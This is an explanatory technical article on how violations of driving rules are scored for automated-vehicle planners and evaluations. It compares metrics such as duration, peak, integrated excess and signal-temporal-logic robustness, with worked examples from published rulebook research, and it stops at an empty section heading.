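# Measuring how badly a driving rule is violated

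## What does it mean to measure a rule violation?

A violation metric is a function that scores how badly a vehicle's motion breaks a driving rule. The score is zero if the vehicle obeys the rule and increases with the severity of the violation. Engineers who build automated vehicles use these scores in the planner, the software that picks the car's path and speed for the next few seconds, and to grade completed drives. They need the scores because driving rules can conflict, leaving a car with no option that obeys them all. The car's choice then depends on what the score measures, which might be how long the violation lasts or how far past the limit the car goes at the worst moment. Two reasonable metrics can therefore lead the same car to take different paths.

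A car that comes up behind a broken-down vehicle makes no progress if it stays in its lane, and it crosses the lane boundary if it passes. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) opens with this case and shows five trajectories for it. A trajectory is the full record of how a vehicle and the road users around it move over a stretch of time. One of the five breaks the rule against collisions and ranks last. Another gets furthest but never returns to its lane. The best one goes about as far and does return.

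Yes-or-no verdicts separate the crash from the rest. But suppose the planner has twenty candidates that all pass safely and return to their lane. One puts its left wheels forty centimetres over the line for three seconds, and another spends fifteen seconds wholly in the oncoming lane. Both left the lane, so a yes-or-no lane rule cannot tell them apart. Such a rule also makes it harder to search for better candidates. A planner usually searches by improving the candidates it already has, and if every candidate is marked "violated", the search has no information about which changes would make the violation less severe. For this reason, Halder and his co-authors consider plain true-or-false logic poorly suited to planning.

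### Excess, and two choices

Most metrics start from the excess, which is how far past a rule's limit the vehicle is at one moment. The excess is zero when the vehicle is within the limit.

For a speed limit, the excess is the car's speed minus the limit. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, mentions a highway with a 65 mph limit where most people drive at 80. An automated car that matches their speed has an excess of 15 mph while it does so.

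For lane keeping, the excess is the distance by which the car's body sticks out past the lane boundary, in metres.

For a clearance rule, the violation is the distance the car should keep from a pedestrian or parked vehicle minus the distance it does keep. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), the required distance is a constant plus an amount proportional to the car's speed. A car passing close to a parked van can therefore reduce its violation by moving over or by slowing down, whereas with a fixed distance only moving over helps.

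Excess belongs to a single moment and a trajectory has many moments, so anyone who writes a violation metric has to make two choices: how to score one moment, and how to combine the moments into one number. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, build this split into their definition of a rule. They have one function for the instant and a second that combines the instants, which may take the maximum, integrate over time or use some other norm. (They add a third step for rules that apply to several road users at once, such as keeping clear of four pedestrians.)

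The crudest way to score a moment is yes or no, and researchers still use it. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) lists 25 rules, each with a threshold that the car either breaches or does not at a given time step. The threshold for pedestrians and cyclists is 0.625 metres, so at any one step, passing a cyclist at 60 centimetres counts the same as passing at 5 centimetres. Scoring each step is still much less crude than giving a single yes or no for the whole drive, because an engineer can count the steps in violation to estimate roughly how long the violation lasted. But the scores don't record how far the car went past the threshold, and no way of combining them can recover that information.

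*Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, an earlier paper by the same group as Xiao and colleagues, scores a violation by its size. For a speed limit, it divides the excess by the car's top speed, squares the result, averages the squares over the drive and takes the square root. A longer breach therefore scores higher. For parked vehicles and pedestrians, it also squares a scaled excess but uses only the worst moment, so ten seconds too close to a pedestrian scores the same as half a second at that distance. The paper's list of rules gives no reason for the difference. The worst moment may be what matters for a collision, but that is a claim about danger that would need to be checked.

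### The 45 km/h example

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard statement of the idea. The researchers worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv, and they say the company's cars use the method. They define a rule as a function $r$ from outcomes to non-negative numbers. An outcome, which they call a realization, is a trajectory in the sense above, with all the other road users included. If $r(x) = 0$, outcome $x$ obeys the rule, and if $r(x) < r(y)$, then $y$ violates it more than $x$ does. They place no other requirements on the function: "Any scalar function will do." They also don't treat any outcome as infeasible, because the car must still pick the least terrible option when every option is terrible.

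Their first illustration is a speed limit of 45 km/h, which they write in three ways.

1. The score is 0 if the car always stays below 45 km/h, and 1 otherwise.
2. The score is the time the car spends above 45 km/h.
3. The score is that time multiplied by $(v_{\max} - 45)$, where $v_{\max}$ is, on the natural reading, the highest speed the car reaches.

To see what each one makes a car do, suppose the car is overtaking a van that is doing 40 km/h. It has to gain 60 metres on the van within 25 seconds because of oncoming traffic. This example ignores the time spent speeding up and slowing down. At 45 km/h the manoeuvre takes 43 seconds, so the car has to break the limit to pass in time. It takes 21.6 seconds at 50 km/h and 7.2 seconds at 70 km/h.

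| Version | Pass at 50 km/h | Pass at 70 km/h | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Time above the limit (s) | 21.6 | 7.2 | 70 km/h |
| Time × peak excess (s·km/h) | 108 | 180 | 50 km/h |

Under the first version, every illegal speed scores 1, so a car that has to break the limit has no reason to hold back. Some other consideration, such as journey time, then decides its speed, and the car may well go very fast. Censi and colleagues call this version naïve, roughly because a rule should still give guidance when the car has to break it.

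They describe the second version as making the car minimise the time it spends over the limit. On an open road, the car therefore drops back below 45 km/h as soon as it can. When overtaking, however, it accelerates as hard as it can, because a faster pass means less time over the limit. Under this version, overtaking at 70 km/h is better than at 50, and 90 would be better still.

The third version reverses that, and the car passes at the lowest speed that fits the gap, a little under 49 km/h. However, this version multiplies the total time above the limit by the largest excess. A car that does 47 km/h for twenty seconds scores 40. If it does 65 for one of those seconds, it scores 400, and doing 65 for the remaining seconds would not raise the score. Adding up the excess second by second would give 58 for the drive with the one-second spike, and every extra second at 65 would raise the total.

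An engineer can also score quantities other than speed this way. For a collision with a person, Censi and colleagues suggest the kinetic energy transferred to the human body, so that a car that cannot avoid the collision will at least brake. Before rulebooks, according to Wongpiromsarn, planners that ranked requirements written in temporal logic (a formal language for statements about time) measured every violation by how long it lasted. Censi and colleagues added a separate metric for each rule and a looser kind of ranking among rules.

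### Where the number goes

A rulebook is a set of rules, each with its own violation metric, ordered by priority. If the priorities put the rules in a single line from most to least important, the rulebook compares trajectories in lexicographic order, which works the way a dictionary orders words. Compare the two trajectories on the top rule. If the scores differ, the lower score wins and the comparison is over. If they are exactly equal, go to the next rule down. (Rulebooks can also leave two rules unranked against each other, in which case some pairs of trajectories have no winner.)

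A rule's metric affects the choice only when the options tie on every higher-ranked rule. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a car stuck behind a parked vehicle. Their ranking put lane keeping above a minimum-speed rule. Stopping behind the vehicle broke only the minimum-speed rule, so stopping won, a result they called undesirable. To get the car past, they had to override their ranking and relax lane keeping, which gave a pass with a lane violation score of 0.058 on a scale from 0 to 1. A better lane metric would not have made passing win under the original ranking, because even a score of 0.0001 loses to zero. They suggest adding a rule about reaching the goal and placing it above lane keeping. Stopping would then lose, and the lane metric would determine which way of passing is best.

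When a high-ranked rule has a finely graded metric, the trajectories that break it almost never tie exactly, so lower-ranked rules hardly affect the choice between them. Wongpiromsarn subtracts a threshold from each score and sets any negative result to zero, so that small differences on a high-ranked rule do not outweigh large differences on lower-ranked ones.

### When the size of the number matters

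A strict lexicographic comparison depends only on which of two scores is larger, so squaring every final score, or adding one and taking the logarithm, changes no decision. A metric used this way only *ranks* drives. Under the second version of the speed rule, a planner that compares scores this way treats 20 seconds as worse than 10, but whether it is twice as bad does not affect the planner's decisions. Other uses depend on how much worse one violation is than another, and there a formula chosen because it puts drives in the right order may lead to decisions that nobody intended.

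The size of each moment's score matters even within a single rule, because the scores are added up over the drive. Suppose one drive is 10 km/h over the speed limit for 10 seconds and another is 20 km/h over for 4 seconds. Adding up the excess for each second gives 100 for the first drive and 80 for the second, so the second is better. Squaring these totals doesn't change the order. But squaring each second's excess before adding gives 1,000 for the first drive and 1,600 for the second, so the first is better.

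Uncertainty creates the same need. Wongpiromsarn considers a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. The score for hitting one is the square of the impact speed. If the car holds its speed, the chance of a collision is 0.001 and the score would be 225, so the expected score is 0.225. If it brakes gently, the score for a collision falls to 175, but some pedestrians take the slowing as an invitation to cross, and the chance rises to 0.01. The expected score is then 1.75. Of these two options, holding speed has the lower expected score, but braking has the lower worst-case score. (Stopping hard or moving a metre sideways avoids the collision altogether, but scores worse on other rules.) If the metric made the faster impact more than ten times as bad as the slower one, it would still rank the impacts in the same order, and braking would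 still have the lower worst-case score, but it would now have the lower expected score too. Whether a 15 m/s impact is ten times as bad as one at about 13 m/s depends on the injuries each causes, which can't be determined from the ranking alone.

Grading a finished drive raises a milder version of the problem. Xiao and colleagues fail a drive whenever they can find a better one. In one test, they fail a drive that scored 0.682 on the minimum-speed rule because an alternative had a lower score of 0.539. They acknowledge that this procedure would also fail a drive only slightly worse than the best available, and they suggest an intermediate grade for such cases. Assigning that grade requires judging how much worse a drive is, so an examiner needs a metric on which the size of a difference is meaningful.

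Violation scores have to meet the strictest requirements when two rules share a rank and the engineer merges their scores. Censi and colleagues do this for a lane change close to a junction. They add the score for changing lane too late, in metres, to a constant times a score for turning sharply, and show that the chosen path changes with the constant. The constant in effect sets how many metres of lateness are as bad as one degree of steering. Xiao and colleagues try to avoid choosing such a constant by scaling every score to lie between 0 and 1 and then comparing the largest, but the scaling still determines how violations of different rules compare. With the formulas from their earlier paper, a car with a top speed of 200 km/h that drives 10 km/h over the limit throughout scores 0.05. If the largest possible lane intrusion is 2 metres, a car that hangs 20 centimetres over the line throughout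 also scores 0.05, so the two violations count as equally bad. With the same software in a car whose top speed is 100 km/h, the same speeding would score 0.1, twice as much.

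## What are the main measures, and how do they rank the same drives?

Suppose four drives cover the same stretch of road, where the limit is 50 km/h. Drive A has 2 seconds at 80 km/h, drive B has 10 seconds at 55, and drive C has 40 seconds at 52. Drive D has five separate one-second bursts at 58. If we ignore the time spent speeding up and slowing down, all four stay within the limit the rest of the time.

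There are eight basic ways to score these drives. Let $e(t)$ be the excess at time $t$, here the speed minus 50, or zero if the car is within the limit. The drive runs from time 0 to time $T$. A square bracket such as $[e(t)>0]$ equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Where software samples the drive in steps, $e_k$ is the excess at step $k$.

| Measure | Formula | Unit | Where it fits best |
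|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | $[\max_t e(t)>0]$ | none | Rules with no middle ground, such as stopping at a red light |
| Violating instants | $\sum_k [e_k>0]$ | steps | Logs that store only a yes or no at each step |
| Episodes | number of unbroken runs of steps with $e_k>0$ | events | Errors a car makes one at a time, such as turning without signalling |
| Duration | $\int_0^T [e(t)>0]\,dt$ | s | Rules where the time matters more than the size, such as blocking a junction |
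| Peak | $\max_t e(t)$ | km/h | Rules where a single moment can do the harm, such as clearance from a pedestrian |
| Integrated excess | $\int_0^T e(t)\,dt$ | km/h·s | Rules where size and time both count, in proportion |
| Integrated excess to the power $p$ | $\int_0^T e(t)^p\,dt$ | (km/h)$^p$·s | The same, when a large excess should cost more ($p>1$) or less ($p<1$) than its proportional share |
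| Duration × peak | $\int_0^T [e(t)>0]\,dt \times \max_t e(t)$ | km/h·s | Records that keep only the length and the maximum |

With ten samples a second, the four drives score as follows.

| Measure | A | B | C | D | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| Violating instants | 20 | 100 | 400 | 50 | A |
| Episodes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | A, B and C tie |
| Duration (s) | 2 | 10 | 40 | 5 | A |
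| Peak (km/h) | 30 | 5 | 2 | 8 | C |
| Integrated excess (km/h·s) | 60 | 50 | 80 | 40 | D |
| Integrated excess, $p=1.5$ | 328.6 | 111.8 | 113.1 | 113.1 | B |
| Duration × peak (km/h·s) | 60 | 50 | 80 | 40 | D |

Each of the four drives ranks best under at least one measure. A planner choosing among them would drive at 80 km/h if it minimised duration and at 52 km/h if it minimised the peak.

For a speed limit, the integrated excess is a distance, since it is speed multiplied by time. Car D's 40 km/h·s is about 11 metres, which is how far it got ahead of a car that held exactly 50 km/h during the bursts. Car A gained about 17 metres and car C about 22, so C is the worst of the four drives on this measure, although it never went more than 2 km/h over the limit.

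### Yes-or-no scores

The 0-or-1 score cannot distinguish between drives that all break the limit, a weakness Censi and colleagues found in the simplest version of their 45 km/h rule. Benchmarks still use it. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) tests driving software on 29 types of scenario built around traffic signs and checks whether the software broke the rule on the sign. It combines that result with whether the car reached its destination, because a car that crashes or gets stuck halfway through a turn may never have had the chance to break the rule.

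*BlurDriving* (2026), a virtual-reality experiment with human drivers, adds a minimum duration to the yes-or-no test. A driver who stays above 50 km/h for more than 5 seconds straight gets a safety score of zero for that trial, the same as for running a red light or hitting something. Under this test, drives B and C score zero, and drives A and D lose nothing for speeding, though A might lose points because the rest of the score depends on how smoothly the driver accelerates. The 5-second allowance is presumably meant to excuse brief lapses, but it applies at any speed, so a driver can go 80 km/h for 4 seconds with no more penalty than at 51.

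### Counting steps and counting events

Multiplying the number of violating instants by the time between samples gives the duration in seconds, so the two measures rank drives the same way if the sampling is fine enough. A log with one sample every two seconds could miss all five of D's bursts or catch all five, so D's estimated duration could be anywhere from 0 to 10 seconds. Counts from two logs are comparable only if the logs have the same sampling rate.

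The yes-or-no condition at each step can also cover a period of time. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, a step violates one rule if the car's average speed over the previous 2 seconds was below 0.5 m/s. A car that has just braked to a halt usually does not violate the rule yet, because the average still includes the time when it was moving.

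To compare drives of different lengths, researchers usually convert the duration of violations into a share of time, and the result can depend on what they divide by. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) checked recorded German and Chinese traffic against formal versions of several rules. For most rules, it divided the violations both by the length of the whole recording and by the time during which the rule applied. The two results differ greatly for the rule on safe lane changes, which in that formalisation applies only at a single instant. About one in four lane changes left too little distance to the vehicle behind, but the violations' share of the whole recording is close to zero. For the rule on following distance, which always applies, the two results agree, and German drivers broke it about 8% of the time.

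An episode count needs a definition of when one episode ends and the next begins, and drive D shows how much depends on it. Foretellix's *Speed Limit Violation*, the documentation for a checker in commercial software for testing automated vehicles, has three settings for this:

- The threshold is the speed limit times a factor that the user chooses. A factor of 1.1 moves it from 50 to 55 km/h, and drives B and C then contain no violation at all.
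- An episode starts only after the car has been above the threshold for a set time. The default is zero. Setting it to 3 seconds would remove drives A and D.
- An episode ends only when the speed falls a set amount below the threshold, by default 2 km/h. With the threshold at 50, the car has to drop below 48.

The last setting stops a car that hovers around 50 km/h from producing a new episode every time it crosses that speed. It also means that the checker records one long episode if car D drops to 49 km/h between its bursts, but five if it drops to 47 km/h.

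*OVPD* (2026), a dataset from an autonomous-driving competition called OnSite, scores each drive out of ten, taking off one point per violation, whatever its size or length. If each burst counts as one event, drives A, B and C get 9 and drive D gets 5. In *VehicleArena* (2026), a simulated city for testing driving software, the score depends on both the number and the length of speeding episodes. A drive starts with 100 points and loses 5 for each episode of 1 to just under 5 seconds and 20 for each episode of 5 seconds or more. If any speed over the limit counts, A loses 5 points and B and C lose 20 each. D loses 25 if the software treats its bursts as separate episodes. D then ranks worst of the four, although it has the lowest integrated excess and no violation under the 5-second test in *BlurDriving*.

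### From duration to peak

Raising the excess to a power $p$ and integrating over time gives a family of measures, with duration at the low-$p$ end and peak at the high-$p$ end. Doubling the excess multiplies the penalty per second by $2^p$. One second at 20 km/h over the limit therefore counts as much as two seconds at 10 over when $p=1$, four seconds when $p=2$, and about 1.4 seconds when $p=0.5$.

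As $p$ approaches zero, $e^p$ approaches 1 for any positive excess $e$. Each second over the limit then adds about 1 to the score, and time within the limit adds nothing, so the score approaches the number of seconds spent over the limit.

As $p$ grows, the largest excess outweighs everything else in the sum. The raw totals become very large, so people usually take the $p$-th root, which brings the score back to km/h and leaves the order of the drives unchanged. A constant excess $e$ that lasts $\tau$ seconds then scores $e\,\tau^{1/p}$. This approaches $e$ as $p$ grows, so the length of the violation matters less and less.

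| Power | A | B | C | D | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p=0.01$ | 2.07 | 10.2 | 40.3 | 5.11 | A |
| $p=0.5$ | 11.0 | 22.4 | 56.6 | 14.1 | A |
| $p=2$ | 1,800 | 250 | 160 | 320 | C |
| $p=20$, with root | 31.1 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 8.7 | C |

The top row is close to the durations (2, 10, 40 and 5 seconds) and the bottom row is close to the peaks (30, 5, 2 and 8 km/h).

The best drive, the one with the lowest score, depends on the power $p$. It is A for powers below about 0.69, D from there to 1.47, B from 1.47 to 1.51, and C above that. B's win at $p=1.5$ is therefore fragile, since D wins at 1.4 and C at 1.6, and evidence about driving probably can't determine the power that precisely.

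Measures from this family are common. Halder and colleagues' review of how researchers score violations in temporal logic cites a proof that many of these scores are special cases of a generalised mean, which is the same construction with an average in place of the total. The speed-limit metric in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* is the case $p=2$, since it takes the root of the mean squared excess. If each of the four drives lasts a minute and the cars have a top speed of 200 km/h, it gives C 0.008, B 0.010, D 0.012 and A 0.027, the same order as the peak gives.

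### Duration times peak

Duration × peak and integrated excess give the same score for every drive in the table because each car holds a single speed whenever it is over the limit. The two measures differ when the excess varies, as in the 45 km/h example with the one-second spike.

Suppose the limit is 50 km/h and a car drives at 80 km/h for 1 second, then at 51 km/h for 40 seconds. Its integrated excess is $30 \times 1 + 1 \times 40 = 70$ km/h·s. Its duration is 41 seconds and its peak excess is 30 km/h, so duration × peak gives 1,230. A second car that drives at a steady 79 km/h for 41 seconds scores $41 \times 29 = 1{,}189$. By duration × peak, the second car drove better, even though the first was only 1 km/h over the limit for 40 of its 41 seconds.

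The product also depends on how the driving is divided into trips. If the car had made the same two violations on separate trips, they would have scored 30 and 40, for a total of 70. Putting them in one drive makes the total more than seventeen times as high. Integrated excess gives the same total however the driving is divided, which is useful for totaling violations over a fleet or a month.

The product is attractive because it needs only two numbers, the largest exceedance and the duration. The checker that Foretellix describes stores both for each episode, but it also stores the average speed. If the car was over the limit for the whole episode, the average speed minus the limit, times the duration, is the integrated excess. For the car above, the average is 51.7 km/h and the integrated excess is 70.

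The proviso matters because of the 2 km/h tolerance. Suppose car D drops to 49 km/h for 9 seconds between each burst and the next, so that the checker merges the bursts into one 41-second episode. The average speed is then about 50.1 km/h, and multiplying the average excess by the duration gives only 4 km/h·s, because the time below the limit cancels most of the excess. The true integrated excess is 40, which duration × peak overestimates at 328. An engineer who wants the integrated excess should compute it from the speed at each step.

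### The same choice for clearance

The same is true of rules that don't concern speed. In *ScenicRules*, a benchmark of driving scenarios with 19 formally defined rules, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) score clearance from other vehicles in two ways. The default is the largest shortfall in distance at any moment of the drive, and the alternative is the sum of the shortfalls over the drive. They note that the choice can change which trajectory ranks better, since the default favours avoiding any single extreme violation and the sum penalises continual small ones.

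Suppose the required clearance is 1 metre and the software samples ten times a second. One car passes a van with a gap of 50 centimetres for 1 second, and another passes with a gap of 90 centimetres for 10 seconds. The second car did better by largest shortfall (0.1 metres against 0.5), but the first did better by the sum of the shortfalls over all samples (5 metres against 10).

Researchers use different measures even for the same rule. For leaving the drivable area, Chang and colleagues use the violation at its worst moment, whereas *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* uses the root mean square of the violation over the drive. For driving on the wrong side of the road, Chang and colleagues instead sum the violation over time.

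### A published metric, step by step

Most published metrics combine several of these operations. For example, Xiao and colleagues score their rule for keeping clear of pedestrians in three steps, first at each moment, then for each pedestrian, and then for the whole drive. Each step gives a score between 0 and 1.

At each moment, the metric compares the gap $d_i$ between the car and pedestrian $i$ with the required distance, $d_1 + v\eta_1$, where $v$ is the car's speed and $d_1$ and $\eta_1$ are constants that the researchers set empirically. It divides any shortfall by the distance the rule would require at the car's top speed, and squares the result:

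$$\varrho_i(t) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{d_1 + v(t)\,\eta_1 - d_i(t)}{d_1 + v_{\max}\,\eta_1}\right)^2$$

For each pedestrian, only the worst moment counts:

$$\rho_i = \max_t \varrho_i(t)$$

The score for the drive is the root of the mean over all $n$ pedestrians:

$$P = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \rho_i}$$

As an example with made-up constants, suppose $d_1$ is 1 metre, the required distance grows by 0.1 metres for each m/s of speed, and the top speed is 40 m/s, so the divisor is 5 metres. A car approaches a single pedestrian at 10 m/s, when the rule requires 2 metres, and at one moment the gap is 1.2 metres. The shortfall is 0.8 metres, so the score for that moment is $(0.8/5)^2 = 0.0256$. The car then brakes to 5 m/s and the gap narrows to 0.9 metres. At that speed the rule requires 1.5 metres, so the shortfall is 0.6 metres and the score is 0.0144. The earlier moment is the worst, even though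 the car came closer afterwards. With a fixed required distance, which Chang and colleagues use for pedestrians, the worst moment would be the closest approach.

The score for the drive is $\sqrt{0.0256} = 0.16$, which is simply 0.8 divided by 5. With one pedestrian, the root undoes the square, so squaring has no effect. It matters only when there are several. If the car comes 0.8 metres short with one pedestrian and keeps its distance from another, it scores 0.113. If it comes 0.4 metres short with each, it scores 0.08. One large shortfall therefore costs more than two small ones that add up to the same amount. (The averaging also opens a loophole, since the second pedestrian brought the score down from 0.16 to 0.113.)

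In the power family, the metric uses an infinite power across time and a power of 2 across people. The same researchers' metric for moving vehicles squares the shortfalls to the left, to the right and in front at each moment, then averages over the whole drive, so the length of the violation does count.

### A pass/fail test that depends on the metric

In the pass/fail test described earlier, Xiao and colleagues failed a drive that scored 0.682 on the minimum-speed rule because a computer search had found a better one that scored 0.539. The road had a vehicle moving in the next lane, a parked vehicle partly in the car's own lane, and a pedestrian. The search first looked for a trajectory that obeyed all the rules and found none, because the car could not keep its distance from both vehicles and stay above the minimum speed. It then relaxed the minimum-speed rule, which had the lowest priority,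 and found the trajectory that scored 0.539. The failed drive, which the researchers had drawn by hand, also broke only that rule.

Both numbers are root-mean-square scores. At each moment, the metric records how far the car's speed is below the minimum, on a scale from 0 (at the minimum) to 1 (as slow as the vehicle can go). It squares these values, averages them over the drive and takes the square root. Very different drives can produce the same score. Suppose both drives last 20 seconds. The failed drive might have crawled at the lowest possible speed for 9.3 seconds and kept to the minimum for the rest, which gives 0.682. The better drive might have stayed at 0.539 on this scale throughout. These speed profiles are invented, but they fit the published scores. Other measures would rate the two profiles as follows.

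| Measure | Drive under test | Alternative | Verdict on the drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root mean square | 0.682 | 0.539 | fail |
| Peak | 1 | 0.539 | fail |
| Integrated shortfall (s) | 9.3 | 10.8 | pass |
| Duration (s) | 9.3 | 20 | pass |
| 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | pass |

A pass here means only that this alternative does not beat the drive. A search aimed at the other measure might find an alternative that does. On these profiles, the drive that failed would also have travelled further in the 20 seconds, because the shortfall in speed, added up over time, is the distance lost.

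The search minimised a combination of control effort and squared violations of the relaxed rule, which is related to the score but not identical to it, so a score below the 0.539 it achieved may have been possible. The search was also given every road user's future position. When Xiao and colleagues shifted the parked vehicle a little and gave a planner only what it could sense within 20 metres, that planner scored 0.6219 on minimum speed, against 0.4410 for the search with full knowledge. The planner's drive would fail the test because the planner lacked information it could not have had.

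In the researchers' two other tests, the verdict does not depend on how they measured the size of a violation. In each, the failed drive broke a clearance rule that the alternative obeyed, so any metric that gives zero for obedience and a positive score for a breach would produce the same result. A tolerance like the one Foretellix builds into its checker could change that. In one of the tests, the failed drive scored 0.01 on clearance from moving vehicles and 0.025 on lane keeping, while the alternative scored 0 and 0.028. If the metric counted the 0.01 as zero, lane keeping would decide the comparison and the failed drive would rank as the better one.

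## How does temporal logic turn a rule into a degree of violation?

With the measures above, an engineer writes a rule and then picks a formula to score it. Signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about measured quantities over time, combines these steps. A rule written in STL, such as "speed always stays below 50 km/h", also defines a score for each drive, called the robustness. The robustness is positive if the drive obeys the rule with some margin and negative if it breaks the rule.

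### From a sentence to a number

An STL rule starts from a margin at one moment. For a 50 km/h limit the margin is $50 - v$, where $v$ is the speed, and the car obeys the limit at that moment if the margin is zero or more. Adding the operator "always", written $\mathbf{G}$ for "globally", gives the whole rule:

$$\mathbf{G}(50 - v \ge 0)$$

Each word in the logic corresponds to an operation on the margins. "Always" takes the smallest margin over the drive, and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two numbers, "or" takes the larger, and "not" flips the sign. Engineers call the result space robustness.

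For the four drives, the space robustness of the speed rule is −30 for A, −5 for B, −2 for C and −8 for D. Halder and colleagues turn robustness into a violation score by flipping its sign and giving zero to every drive whose robustness is not negative. For a plain "always" rule, the score is therefore the peak excess, so C ranks best.

Fainekos and Pappas proposed graded truth values of this kind for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*. Donzé and Maler (2010) presented several variants in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*. These cover how far a trajectory is from breaking or satisfying a rule in time as well as in space.

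When a rule has a condition, its score depends on more than the peak violation. The logic treats "if P then Q" as "not P, or Q", so the rule's robustness is the larger of P's margin with its sign flipped and Q's margin. Suppose a 30 km/h limit applies within 100 metres of a school, and a car passes at 60 km/h, coming no closer than 95 metres. The condition holds by 5 metres and the speed is 30 km/h too high. The larger of −5 and −30 is −5, so the violation score is 5. Under an unconditional limit, the same speed would score 30. The score of 5 is in metres, so it would be 0.005 if the software stored distances in kilometres.

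Many real traffic rules apply only under certain conditions. One of Halder and colleagues' experiments uses 12 rules, including one that requires the car to make way if an ambulance is close and another that requires it to keep a safe distance from a vehicle ahead in the same lane unless that vehicle has just cut in. They note that the margins in their rules have very different ranges and leave normalising them to future work.

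The margin can also mislead, because a car 20 centimetres inside its lane has the same margin whether it is running parallel to the line or drifting towards it. *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates* (2022) argues that engineers usually define margins without considering how vehicles move, and that any inaccuracy then spreads through the whole formula. It proposes generating a set of possible trajectories for the vehicles concerned over a short period and checking each against the rule.

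### Soundness

Many researchers replace the minimum and maximum with other operations, and some replacements can give a drive a value with the wrong sign. Halder and colleagues call a robustness measure *sound* if a value of zero or more guarantees that the drive obeyed the rule, which means every violation is penalized. They call it *reverse sound* if a negative value guarantees that the drive broke the rule, which means only violations are penalized.

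Space robustness has both properties. A smoothed version that they also test is sound but not reverse sound. It replaces the smallest of the margins $\kappa_1, \dots, \kappa_z$ with

$$-\frac{1}{\nu}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{z} e^{-\nu\kappa_i}$$

This value changes gradually when any of the margins changes, which suits gradient-based search methods. It never exceeds the true minimum, so it is negative whenever the rule is violated, but it can also be negative when every margin is positive. Halder and colleagues set $\nu$ to 10 and plan over 16 sampled moments. If a car stays 20 centimetres inside its lane at all 16, its smoothed robustness is about −0.08, and it is penalised even though it obeyed the rule. It would have to stay about 28 centimetres inside to avoid the penalty.

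### How long the verdict lasts

Time robustness replaces the margin at each moment with how long the verdict stays the same. "Left" time robustness looks forward from that moment, "right" time robustness looks backward, and a combined version requires the verdict to hold equally far in both directions. When an "always" rule is violated, the left and right versions both give the length of the longest continuous violation. That length is about 2 seconds for drive A, 10 for B, 40 for C and 1 for D.

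D therefore ranks better than A, although A spent less time over the limit in total. D could contain fifty one-second bursts and still score 1. Like duration, the measure does not reflect the size of the excess.

The measure's purpose helps explain these gaps. *Temporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) studies the measure as a way to quantify how well a system copes with uncertain timing, and credits Donzé and Maler with a first attempt at defining it. If a car will clear a junction two seconds before a lorry arrives, it matters how much the timing can slip before the car breaks the rule. Using the same number to grade a violation goes beyond this use.

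The definitions that Halder and colleagues print also miss the shortest violations. They count how many further steps the verdict lasts, so a violation that lasts a single sampled step scores zero, the same as no violation. Taken literally, that contradicts their statement that all the measures they compare are sound.

Ordinary STL can limit the length of one unbroken violation, for example with the rule "at every moment, the speed returns to 50 km/h or less within 5 seconds". But it cannot limit the total time in violation over a drive, according to *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2025), which adds an operator for this purpose. The operator counts the time steps at which a statement is true and compares the count with a threshold. With it, an engineer can write "no more than 4 seconds above 50 km/h in any minute". If D's five bursts fall within one minute, D breaks that rule and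 A obeys it.

### Averages

Space robustness depends on a single sample. Ahmad, Vasile and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Measures and Monitors for Time Window Temporal Logic*, say that it "masks" most of the signal, and they adapt an alternative called arithmetic-geometric mean robustness. In one of their examples, a signal has to stay at 4 or above for six time steps somewhere within a ten-step window. One signal would succeed but for a single sample at 2, and another fails more broadly. Space robustness is −2 for both, while the mean-based robustness is −0.35 for the first and −0.61 for the second.

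Ahmad and colleagues also compare −0.35 directly with −2 and conclude that the standard measure is too pessimistic. That comparison is weak because their measure uses margins scaled to lie between −1 and 1 and then halved, so it could not reach −2 for any signal. The difference between −0.35 and −0.61 is better evidence because both numbers are on the same scale.

When a drive breaks an "always" rule, the arithmetic-geometric mean is the average excess over all samples, counting samples that satisfy the rule as zero. This equals the integrated excess divided by the length of the drive, so the two measures rank drives of equal length the same way. They can rank drives of different lengths differently, since ten seconds at 55 km/h add ten times as much to the mean in a one-minute drive as in a ten-minute one.

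Halder and colleagues include two more averages, which they credit to Finkeldei, Wolf and colleagues' *Enhanced Traffic Rule Monitoring Using Model-Predictive and Duration-Aware Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper that shares a co-author, Matthias Althoff, with theirs. For a broken rule, the *duration* measure is the share of samples at which the car violates the rule, and the *duration-severity* measure is the average excess. For a broken "always" rule, the duration-severity formula is the same as the arithmetic-geometric mean. The two formulas differ on drives that obey the rule, where the violation score is zero anyway, and on rules that contain "or" or "eventually".

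A generalised mean covers most of these cases. For a broken rule, the robustness is

$$-\left(\frac{1}{z}\sum_{i=1}^{z}\max(0,-\kappa_i)^{\nu}\right)^{1/\nu}$$

This is the power family from the previous section with an average in place of the total. Duration is the exception, because as $\nu$ approaches zero, the score of any drive that obeys the rule part of the time also goes to zero. An engineer can recover the duration only by dropping the final root.

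### Two excursions of equal depth

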